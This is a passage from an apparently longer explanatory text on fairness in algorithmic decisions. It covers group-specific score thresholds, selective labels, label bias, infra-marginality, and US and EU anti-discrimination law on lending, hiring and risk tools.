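Suppose the lender had approved everyone except half of Group B's applicants in bands 1 and 2. Its records would then include only half of the people in those Group B bands who would have repaid. Group B would actually have 300 potential repayers instead of 200, with 80 in band 1, 120 in band 2 and 100 in bands 3 and 4. The equal opportunity rule, which accepts two-thirds of band 2, would give loans to 180 of them, a true positive rate of 0.60, although the lender's records would show 0.70 for both groups.

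Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the remaining gap residual unfairness. They prove that, under certain conditions, it harms the same group that the old decisions harmed. This happens when past lenders approved creditworthy members of one group at lower scores than they required of the other group. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, thresholds based only on approved loans were always harsher on the disadvantaged group than thresholds based on everyone.

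The lender can correct for this by giving some borrowers more weight. In the example, each recorded borrower in Group B's bands 1 and 2 represents two applicants, so the lender gives each a weight of 2. The corrected table shows 300 potential repayers in Group B, and the lender finds that it must accept 92% of band 2. To calculate the weights, the lender needs to know how many people it refused at each score in each group, but not whether they would have repaid.

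Reweighting works only if past decisions depended on information the lender still has. If loan officers turned down applicants who seemed unreliable in person, the approved applicants may differ from the refused ones, even at the same score. Kallus and Zhou add that applicants with good alternatives may go elsewhere. And if the lender never approved anyone in a score band, reweighting can't estimate outcomes there. Randomized thresholds help because a lender that accepts two-thirds of a band by lottery knows that each of those borrowers should count 1.5 times, and that the applicants it refused are no different on average.

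Kallus and Zhou also looked at New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police recorded what they found on the people they searched. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and set thresholds so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. The rates were equal only among people the police had stopped. After reweighting the data by race and police precinct to match the city's population, Kallus and Zhou estimated that the rule would target 11% of white people, 14% of black people, 15% of black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people who were innocent. These estimates assume that the people stopped were typical of others of their race in the same precinct, which is doubtful if officers had reasons for choosing whom to stop.

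Some decisions change the outcome. A student at risk of failing may pass because the school provided a tutor, and the school's records then show only a pass. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) argue that a tool for assigning tutors should be judged on what would have happened without a tutor. Their criterion, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal error rates across groups among people who would have had the same outcome without intervention.

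They illustrate the difference with a tool that flags 80% of students who fail and 10% of those who pass, in both groups, so it satisfies ordinary equalized odds. Among students who would fail without help, 60% of the minority group and 40% of the majority have tutors. If tutoring enables half of those with tutors to pass, the tool flags 59% of the minority students who need a tutor, against 66% of the majority. This is because more of the minority students who needed help got it and passed, so they look in the records like students who never needed it. The gap widens as tutoring becomes more effective.

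Mishler and colleagues correct the gap by keeping Hardt and colleagues' linear program but estimating its numbers differently. One model predicts each person's outcome without the intervention, and another predicts each person's chance of receiving it. For people who received the intervention, the method uses the predicted outcome. For everyone else, it adds a correction to the prediction: the actual outcome minus the predicted one, divided by the estimated chance of not receiving the intervention. The estimate's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly rough models can still produce a good estimate.

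This requires data on scores, groups and outcomes, plus enough background information to explain who received the intervention. Everyone must also have had some chance of not receiving it. The researchers need the background information only once, to set the rule, which then uses only the score and the group.

Mishler and colleagues tried the method on 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data, counting anyone who stayed in jail for more than three days as detained. Among people who would not have reoffended if released, they estimated that COMPAS rated 43% of black defendants and 24% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who would have reoffended, it rated 30% of black defendants and 53% of white defendants low-risk. After an adjustment that let each rate differ between the groups by up to 5 percentage points, the high-risk rates became 39% for black defendants and 42% for white defendants,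 and the low-risk rates became 36% and 41%. The share of wrong ratings rose from 36% to 39%. The background data covered only sex, age, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge, so they present the figures as an illustration and draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS.

### When the population changes

Even a perfect table of the joint distribution describes past data, and base rates can change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study fixed thresholds when a group's base rate changes but the score distributions of its repayers and defaulters do not. The group's true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a rule that satisfied equal opportunity or equalized odds still does. A rule that satisfied demographic parity generally no longer does, because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate.

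If Group B's base rate fell from 0.40 to 0.30, the lender would accept 42% of Group B instead of 45% under its demographic parity rule. Under its equal opportunity rule, it would still meet the fairness criterion by accepting 70% of repayers in each group, but the share of accepted Group B borrowers who repay would fall from 54% to 43%, making the rule more expensive.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful rule with fixed thresholds can satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of base rates only if the changes in base rates happen to cancel out. For the lender, a 10-point fall in Group B's base rate would have to coincide with a 6-point fall in Group A's.

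Under the same assumption, a lender can estimate the new base rate before any new loans come due. If s is the share of new applicants who score above a given cut-off, then

base rate = (s − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If 29% of Group B's new applicants are in bands 3 and 4, this gives (0.29 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.30. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to correct the scores and reset the thresholds for demographic parity. The estimate is rough for a small group, because dividing by 0.50 − 0.20 magnifies the sampling error. With 500 new applicants, its standard error is about 7 percentage points.

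The assumption may be wrong, because applicants' scores could also have fallen while the chance of repayment in each band stayed the same. The same distribution of new scores would then imply a base rate of 0.39, and the true and false positive rates would have changed as well. Only new outcomes can show which explanation is right. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) notes that most methods for keeping decisions fair under such changes assume a particular kind of change or require advance knowledge of the new population. It instead proposes training a classifier that stays fair as the mix of groups varies, which a buyer of scores can't do.

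Real changes may not follow a simple pattern. Davis and colleagues used data from more than 1.7 million operations to study models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tracked their performance through 2023. Performance gaps between black and white patients and between women and men changed over time, both in the original models and in versions they recalibrated whenever overall accuracy fell. Recalibration sometimes closed a gap that had opened and sometimes widened it. It affected overall performance more than it affected the gaps, so an institution that monitors only overall accuracy could keep a model well calibrated for years and not notice that error rates had diverged between groups.

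## Using group membership at the moment of decision

An institution that applies group-specific thresholds must know every new applicant's group, and it openly treats people differently because of it. Under the invented lender's equal opportunity rule, a Group B applicant in band 2 has a two-thirds chance of a loan while a Group A applicant in the same band has none, although 40% of borrowers in that band repay in either group. If the groups are races or sexes, a refused Group A applicant can point to race or sex as the only reason for the difference. American and European law often forbids institutions to use race or sex in decisions, even to help a disadvantaged group, and sometimes forbids them to ask about either.

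### Separate cut-offs on employment tests

American law is most direct about hiring. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to prohibit adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using "different cutoff scores" for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code (2011), makes no exception for adjustments meant to help.

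Congress was reacting to a federal programme of the 1980s, in which the US Employment Service and many state job agencies gave job-seekers an aptitude test and reported their results as percentiles within their own group (black, Hispanic, or everyone else). An employer who then took everyone above the 55th percentile would accept 45% of each group, which is demographic parity. The same method would give the invented lender exactly the rule calculated earlier. The separate cut-offs were inside the reported score, where the employer couldn't see them. In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council defended such adjustments on grounds close to Cole's, arguing that the test predicted job performance imperfectly and that capable minority workers bore more of the resulting mistakes. Congress banned the practice, by then known as "race-norming", two years later.

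The ban covers "employment related tests", and it is unclear whether a score that a vendor's model computes from a CV counts as one. Even if it doesn't, Title VII also makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in an employment decision, and it is hard to argue that race is not a motivating factor when the cut-off depends on it.

### Collecting and using race in credit

Credit law regulates asking about an applicant's group membership separately from using it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers the rules, Regulation B, which implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex.

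Home loans are the main exception. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask applicants who are buying or refinancing their main home for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants may decline, in which case the lender notes their ethnicity, race and sex as far as it can from their appearance or surname. Some small-business lenders must collect similar data about a firm's owners, although the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* reports that a May 2026 rule narrowed this requirement. Any lender may also ask applicants for such data to test its own compliance. It must then tell them that they don't have to answer and that federal law prohibits discrimination based on their answer.

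The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) prohibits lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", even when they have that information, unless another law permits or requires it. The CFPB's 2026 amendments did not change this provision. A mortgage lender can draw up a table of scores, races and outcomes, calculate its error rates for each group, and work out the thresholds that would equalize them, but it can't apply those thresholds. A credit card company usually has no record of race, so it can't draw up the table unless it runs a self-test.

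According to the official interpretations in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a variable and may favour elderly applicants, but it may not count their age against them. It may not use any other protected characteristic as a variable, so a lower cut-off for older borrowers might be lawful where a lower cut-off for women would not be.

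Until recently a lender could also set up a special purpose credit programme, the nearest thing in American credit law to a group-specific threshold. The lender had to write a plan identifying a class of people who would probably be refused or offered worse terms under its usual standards, and it could make race or sex a condition of joining. The 2026 rule bars profit-making lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex, alone or in combination, to decide who is eligible. To use another protected characteristic, such as religion, they need evidence that each participant would otherwise not have received the credit because of that characteristic. The new limits don't apply to non-profit organizations or to programmes that federal or state law authorizes. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the eight federal agencies that encouraged such programmes in 2022 have all withdrawn that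 advice.

### The retreat from disparate impact

A rule can also be unlawful because of its effects. A claim of disparate impact challenges a policy that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. The lender's single cut-off, which accepts 45% of Group A and 32% of Group B, could prompt such a claim. An institution may therefore face a claim whether it leaves the gap or closes it by treating the groups differently.

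In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that rest on disparate impact (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The order also made it government policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, which has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment since 1971 and in housing since 2015.

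The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims. Regulation B had recognized an "effects test" since 1977, based on congressional committee reports. The CFPB removed it in April 2026, arguing that the Act itself contains no language about effects. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading.

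On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the rule in federal court. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such suit. The plaintiffs want to restore the effects test and the older rules on special purpose programmes.

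Even if they won completely, the invented lender still could not lawfully set thresholds by race, because the effects test never lifted the ban on considering race in an individual decision. The test did give lenders a reason to measure gaps and to look for a score or policy that produced smaller ones, and they have less reason to do so without it.

### Is every adjustment affirmative action?

Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts would probably treat most fairness adjustments as affirmative action and strike many of them down. Their closest precedent is *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), in which the Supreme Court rejected a University of Michigan admissions system that gave under-represented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. A separate threshold for one group also gives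 membership a fixed weight, since lowering the cut-off by 20 points has the same effect as adding 20 points to its members' scores. On the same day, the Court upheld the Michigan law school's admissions system, which considered race as part of an individual review and gave it no fixed weight.

A good aim or accurate statistics do not make such a rule lawful. In 2007 the Court struck down Seattle's use of race to break ties for places in oversubscribed schools, although the aim was integration. In an earlier case it rejected a higher minimum drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. It also refused to let a pension plan charge women more on the ground that women live longer on average. A lender that showed its score to be less informative about Group B would likewise be relying on a true generalization about a group.

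The Court's 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* went further and rejected the race-conscious admissions of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, neither of which used a points system like Michigan's. The majority objected that the programmes had no measurable goals or end point, and that when places are limited, a benefit to some applicants burdens others. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, if the college judges them as individuals. A college that set a lower cut-off for one race would now have no admissions precedent to rely on.

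Ho and Xiang had already looked for a defence elsewhere, in cases about government contracts. There, the Court has let public bodies use explicit racial preferences to remedy discrimination for which they were themselves responsible, if they had a "strong basis in evidence". The size of the adjustment would have to match the body's share of responsibility. The 2023 majority still recognized an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination, so this defence remains available, but it is narrow. An equal opportunity threshold closes the whole gap, whoever caused it. A court couldn't tell from scores, groups and outcomes how much of the gap came from its own past decisions.

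Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, thinks people who make this defence concede too much. A court should ask whether the adjustment discriminates against anybody before asking whether affirmative action doctrine excuses it. Institutions collect data on race and recruit from a wider pool of applicants without having to justify either practice under that doctrine. An employer that drops an arbitrary requirement because it keeps out black applicants hasn't preferred anyone. Building a model involves choices, such as which outcome to predict and which data to use, and several equally accurate models may rank the same people differently. In that case, no "true" ranking exists for a fairness adjustment to depart from, and nobody has a right to the result one particular model would have given them.

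Kim's argument is strongest for changes made while building a model and weakest for group-specific thresholds. When a buyer leaves the score unchanged, there is a clear baseline. The Group A applicant in band 2 can show a difference in treatment by changing only the group label, without imagining another model. Nobody in Group A lost a loan when the lender lowered Group B's cut-off, but that doesn't help the lender, because the comparison is with the Group B applicant who has the same score. Kim accepts that some strategies are probably unlawful and treats the use of race at the moment of prediction as a special case, where the law is uncertain but some uses have a good defence. Congress has left little room for such a defence of separate cut-offs, at least for employment tests.

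So the two sides disagree less about thresholds than about how the score is built. If Kim is right, a vendor needs no special justification to collect better data on a poorly predicted group or to choose a fairer outcome to predict, but the buyer of a finished score can't do either.

### The European Union

European data-protection law has recently become less strict. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets institutions process "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, only in limited circumstances. Age and gender are not special categories, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes, so a bank can measure its error rates for men and women much more easily than for ethnic groups.

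The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. It gave no such permission to "deployers", who are usually the buyers of a score. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. The permission now extends to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The article doesn't require them to look for bias.

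To meet the conditions, the institution must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict reuse and access, document why it needed the data, keep other parties from seeing it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission proposed a test of necessity, which the Council and Parliament raised to strict necessity. The campaign network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still counts the treatment of special categories of data among the safeguards that the reform weakens or complicates.

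Calculating thresholds fits these conditions reasonably well. A bank could match ethnicity to past scores and outcomes, produce the table of counts, and delete the individual records. Applying the thresholds fits badly, because the bank would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used them. It might argue that it corrects the bias again with each decision and can delete the applicant's ethnicity straight afterwards, but Article 4a doesn't settle the point. The GDPR also limits an institution's use of data to the purpose for which it collected the data. In one scenario in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), an employer gathers sensitive data to correct a bias in recruitment and then uses it for something else, which breaches both the GDPR and the AI Act. A separate proposal to amend EU rules on data and privacy was still before the legislators in July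 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

An institution that is allowed to process someone's ethnicity may still be barred from treating that person differently because of it. EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination regardless of motive, and *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) concludes that institutions must keep protected characteristics out of the decisions this law covers. The EU ban is broader than American law on disparate treatment, which requires an intent to discriminate.

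The exception is "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage. EU directives let member states permit it but don't require them to, so a threshold that is defensible in one country may be unlawful in another. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) finds that group-specific thresholds resemble quotas more than any other fairness intervention does. The Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men where the employer still considers each candidate individually, and has rejected automatic preferences. This test is awkward to apply to scores, because candidates whom an interviewer would call equally good seldom have the same score to two decimal places, and a threshold applies automatically unless someone reviews each case. *The Neutrality Fallacy* asks whether hiring a woman over a man who scored 0.92 would count as positive action.

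### Leaving the group out of the decision

These laws give institutions a reason to look for rules that use group membership only in design or training, not when someone applies. In a strict black-box setting, such a rule can use only the score. Suppose the lender wants demographic parity and must give everyone in the same band the same chance of a loan. Group A is more concentrated in bands 3 and 4, and Group B in bands 1 and 2, so the lender has to favour low scores. The rule with the fewest mistakes accepts all of bands 2 and 3 and only 30% of band 4. It makes 629 mistakes, compared with 423 when the lender can see the group.

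One extra piece of information, where applicants live, changes this. Suppose that 80% of Group B and 20% of Group A live in the east of a city, and that where people live is unrelated to repayment among people of the same group and band. Starting from its single cut-off, the lender can reach parity by also accepting 68% of the band 2 applicants from the east.

| Rule | Information used for each applicant | Selection rate, A and B | Mistakes |
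|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, no parity | Score | 0.45, 0.32 | 410 |
| Separate thresholds | Score and group | 0.45, 0.45 | 423 |
| District rule | Score and district | 0.48, 0.48 | 433 |
| Same chance for everyone in a band | Score | 0.54, 0.54 | 629 |

The district rule leads to 23 extra mistakes, compared with 13 for separate thresholds. It adds 116 loans, 34 of them to Group A applicants who live in the east. The 30 Group B applicants in band 2 who live in the west get none of these loans, though they belong to the group the rule is meant to help and are just as likely to repay.

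Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley made a general version of this argument in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). They examined "disparate learning processes", methods that use the group in training but not in the decision. If the other features reveal the group completely, such a method can indirectly reproduce group-specific thresholds. If they reveal it only partly, the method favours people who resemble a group. In the paper's invented hiring example, women have longer hair and less work experience than men, and only experience matters for the job. Training for parity makes the model favour long hair, which helps long-haired men and penalizes short-haired women. Lipton and colleagues show that separate thresholds reach parity with the smallest loss of accuracy, and they argue that an institution that wants parity should pursue it openly.

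A model that doesn't use group membership can also weight its features wrongly. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that predicts job performance from the number of optional computer science courses an applicant took. The number predicts performance well for the majority but is almost useless for minority applicants, many of whom avoided the courses because they felt unwelcome. A model without group membership as an input gives the courses too much weight, which leads the company to turn down capable minority applicants.

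Neural networks appear to learn the proxies on their own. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained networks to meet demographic parity without giving them the group as an input. The more strictly the training enforced parity, the more accurately the researchers could predict race or gender from the network's internal state. They then built a network with one output for the task and another that predicted the group, and combined the two into a single score. Its decisions closely matched those of the networks trained for parity. In effect, those networks estimated the group and moved the cut-off accordingly, much as the income model that Wilms and Heitz examined seemed to do. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such training is disparate treatment and probably unlawful in many American settings.

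*Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (2024), by Chen, Klochkov and Liu, makes the estimate explicit and adjusts a finished model. For demographic parity, the method starts from the unadjusted decision and gives each person a bias score:

bias score = (how far reversing the decision would narrow the gap) / (expected number of extra mistakes).

The numerator of a person's bias score is the difference between two ratios. Each ratio is the probability that the person belongs to one of the groups, divided by that group's share of the population. The denominator is |2p − 1|, where p is the person's chance of the good outcome. An institution reverses the decisions with the highest bias scores until the gap is small enough.

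In the lender's case, an eastern applicant in band 2 has a 71% chance of belonging to Group B, which makes up a third of applicants, and a 29% chance of belonging to Group A. The numerator of the bias score is 0.71 / 0.33 − 0.29 / 0.67, or about 1.7. The denominator is 0.2, because 40% of the band repay, so the score is about 8.4. Refusing a western applicant in band 3 scores 3.3, and accepting an eastern one in band 1 scores 2.9. The lender therefore starts with the eastern applicants in band 2 and reaches parity before reversing any other decisions, which gives the district rule again. For equalized odds, the method combines two bias scores, one for each error rate.

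Every workable rule here needs more than the joint distribution of score, group and outcome. Disparate learning processes need the features and control over training. The bias-score method doesn't change the model, but it needs features to estimate each person's group, and errors in that estimate can distort the correction just as wrong labels do. A lender that buys its scores may still be able to estimate group from its applicants' names and addresses.

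It is doubtful that a lender may use proxies this way. Ho and Xiang think proxies carry less legal risk than race itself on a formal reading, but a court could treat them as a substitute for race. The CFPB's 2026 interpretation is stricter. It prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies if a lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that chose the eastern district to close a racial gap would have trouble denying that intention, because its own calculations would be evidence of it.

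## What score, group and outcome cannot reveal

The invented lender's records show that people who repay are more likely to get a loan in Group A than in Group B, but they don't show why. The reason affects whether the lender should correct the gap, and Hardt and colleagues prove that data on score, group and outcome can't always reveal the reason. They construct two imaginary worlds in which the best possible score works in very different ways. Many people would call the score unfair in one world and fair in the other, yet score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both.

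### Two worlds with the same data

In both worlds, half the population belongs to group 1 and half to group −1. The outcome Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default.

In the profiling world, the groups repay at different rates:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)),

which is 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1. The lender has two features. X₁ marks the person's group, as the language spoken at home might, and always equals A. X₂ describes past financial activity and equals Y plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Repayers in the two groups have the same distribution of X₂, and so do defaulters, so a score based on X₂ alone would satisfy equalized odds. But adding the group marker improves the predictions, and the best score is

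R = X₁ + X₂.

Two people with the same financial history therefore get scores two points apart if they belong to different groups.

In the income world, the lender has one feature, X₃, such as income, and the chance of repaying depends on nothing else:

P(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

Incomes differ between the groups. In group a, a share 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)) of people have incomes drawn from a normal distribution centred on a + 1, and the rest from one centred on a − 1, both with standard deviation 1. The best score is R = X₃, so people with the same income get the same score whatever their group.

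The joint distribution is the product P(A) × P(R | A) × P(Y | R, A), so we only need to compare these three factors.

- The groups are the same size in both worlds.
- In the profiling world, scores in group a centre on a + 1 for repayers and on a − 1 for defaulters, and repayers make up 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)) of the group. This is the same mixture as the incomes in the income world.
- In the profiling world, the odds that someone in group a will repay are e^(2a) before the lender sees the score. A score of r multiplies these odds by e^(2(r − a)), the ratio of the two normal curves at r. The product is e^(2r), so the chance of repaying is 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)). The group has cancelled out, leaving the formula for the income world.

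Every oblivious test must therefore give the same result in both worlds. The score is calibrated, since people with the same score are equally likely to repay in either group, but it fails equalized odds. A single cut-off at 0 minimizes mistakes, but it gives loans to 98% of repayers in group 1 and only 50% of those in group −1. Using cut-offs of 1 for group 1 and −1 for group −1 brings both figures to 84% and both false positive rates to 16%, but it doubles the share of wrong decisions from 8% to 16%.

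In the profiling world, this adjustment removes the group marker's effect. Both cut-offs amount to requiring X₂ to be above 0, so the lender judges everyone by the same financial history. In the income world, the same adjustment makes the lender require an income two points higher from group 1. Someone who approves of the first policy could easily object to the second. Others would defend both, for example because they think past discrimination caused the difference in incomes.

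Even with the features, an auditor may not be able to tell which world the lender is in. Suppose the auditor has all three features for everyone, and X₃ always equals X₁ + X₂. Income (X₃) might determine repayment, with X₂ being income minus the group marker (X₁). Or X₂ might reflect repayment directly, with X₃ being X₂ plus the marker. The data fit both explanations. Knowing that X₃ is income makes the first more plausible, but only because of a belief about what causes people to repay. An experiment that raised some people's incomes could test that belief, because repayment would improve only if income determines it.

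Someone could also exploit the limits of such data deliberately. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with at least a 30% risk of reoffending, where 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. A risk tool uses arrest records to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only black defendants. An outsider with the scores and outcomes would notice the difference in detention rates but couldn't tell whether the tool left out useful information about white defendants or none was available. The researchers know of no organization that has done this on purpose, but carelessness could have the same effect, so they recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions.

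### When the recorded outcome is skewed

The two worlds at least record the outcome correctly. When the record is skewed, thresholds equalize error rates only relative to that record.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Here a higher score means greater need. At the hospital studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients.

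The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people's care costs more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, 58% more than the white patients' average of 1.2, but their care cost only 12% more. Black patients made almost twice as many emergency visits as white patients and fewer outpatient visits. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

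Someone adjusting decisions with only scores, race and costs would have had little reason to suspect this. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the models predicted costs equally well for both groups.

If the outcome is cost, a programme can satisfy equal opportunity and still help fewer of the seriously ill patients in one group than in another. Suppose two groups each have 100 seriously ill patients, of whom 80 in the first group and 50 in the second go on to have high costs. A programme selects 90% of high-cost patients and 10% of the others in both groups, regardless of illness. It satisfies equal opportunity as measured by cost, but it helps 74 of the seriously ill patients in the first group and only 50 in the second.

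Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave them a second, better measure of need. Such data are often unavailable. For crime, courts usually know only about arrests and convictions, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that adding information to a model can then improve its predictions of the recorded outcome but worsen its predictions of the real one. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested again.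 In that case, adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

A court that picked the vendor whose score best predicted arrests could therefore end up with the worse score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition for leaving a feature out: after accounting for the other features, it is related to the record in one direction and to the real outcome in the other. Nobody has observed the real outcome, so checking this usually requires assumptions about it. In their study of 25,918 felony arrests, they had to simulate who went on to offend.

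Corbett-Davies and Goel (*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, 2018) call this kind of error "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They consider lending an easier case because a missed payment is exactly the event the lender wants to predict. That is true of borrowers, but the lender has no outcomes for the people it refused.

### Different risks under the same threshold

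Error rates can also differ when the record is accurate and the score is exactly right. Suppose another lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance. Groups C and D are the same size and have the same base rate of 60%.

| Chance of repaying | Decision | Group C: people | Group C: repayers | Group D: people | Group D: repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
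| 90% | Accept | 100 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| 60% | Accept | 100 | 60 | 200 | 120 |
| 30% | Refuse | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| All | | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 |

The true positive rate is 83% (150/180) in Group C and 92% (165/180) in Group D. The false positive rates are 42% and 71%. The rates differ because more of Group D falls in the middle row, even though the lender has held everyone to the same standard and judged every risk correctly. If the lender raises the cut-off to 70%, the gap reverses, and it accepts 50% of Group C's repayers but only 25% of Group D's.

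Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A lender's standard shows in how it treats applicants at the margin, which is the cut-off, but error rates also depend on applicants further away. To equalize the true positive rates at the 50% cut-off, the lender could refuse one in eight of the Group D applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, while accepting every Group C applicant with the same chance.

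The longer 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, uses diabetes screening to illustrate the problem. In a sample of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they test 79% and 67%. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But they would then miss some Asian Americans at relatively high risk and test some white Americans who are better off without the test. The paper proves that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

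Hardt and colleagues defend closing such gaps because doing so shifts the "burden of uncertainty" from applicants to the lender, which can invest in better predictions. In the income world, the single cut-off accepts 92% of group 1, where 88% repay, and 8% of group −1, where 12% repay. The decisions therefore exaggerate the real difference between the groups. The lender denies loans to half of group −1's repayers because it can't tell them apart from people who will default.

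Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence that a score lacks information about one group. They built a model to predict violent reoffending from the Florida COMPAS data. Its scores distinguished people who reoffended from those who did not about equally well for black and white defendants, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 and 0.75. Yet at a threshold of 25%, the model flagged a much larger share of the black defendants who did not reoffend than of the white defendants who did not. They then made the predictions for black defendants worse by grouping people of different risk and giving everyone in a group the group's average score. The false positive rates became equal once the area for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

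They also point out that a policy that harms a group can lower its false positive rate. Suppose a court detains 300 of the 1,000 black defendants who would not reoffend. Prosecutors then start charging minor drug offences, and the court releases all 500 of the additional black defendants, none of whom would reoffend. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, although no one is better off and 500 more people have been charged.

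This is a strong objection to equalizing false positive rates alone. It is weaker against equalized odds, because a court that worsened its predictions for one group would also miss more of that group's dangerous defendants. Better information also tends to help. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers have less infra-marginality.

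The argument about who bears the burden of uncertainty works better for loans than for diabetes tests. A lender can absorb some losses so that reliable applicants aren't harmed by its uncertainty. In diabetes screening, patients bear the consequences of both missed cases and false alarms, so moving the thresholds mostly shifts harm from one patient to another.

People's judgements of fairness also depend on what they know about a gap between groups. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-prediction systems used for two racial groups. When models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or when participants didn't know their accuracy, they preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to see a system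 that kept the difference as fairer. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and data-science groups on LinkedIn, so the results may not reflect the views of patients or the wider public.

### Gaps inside a group

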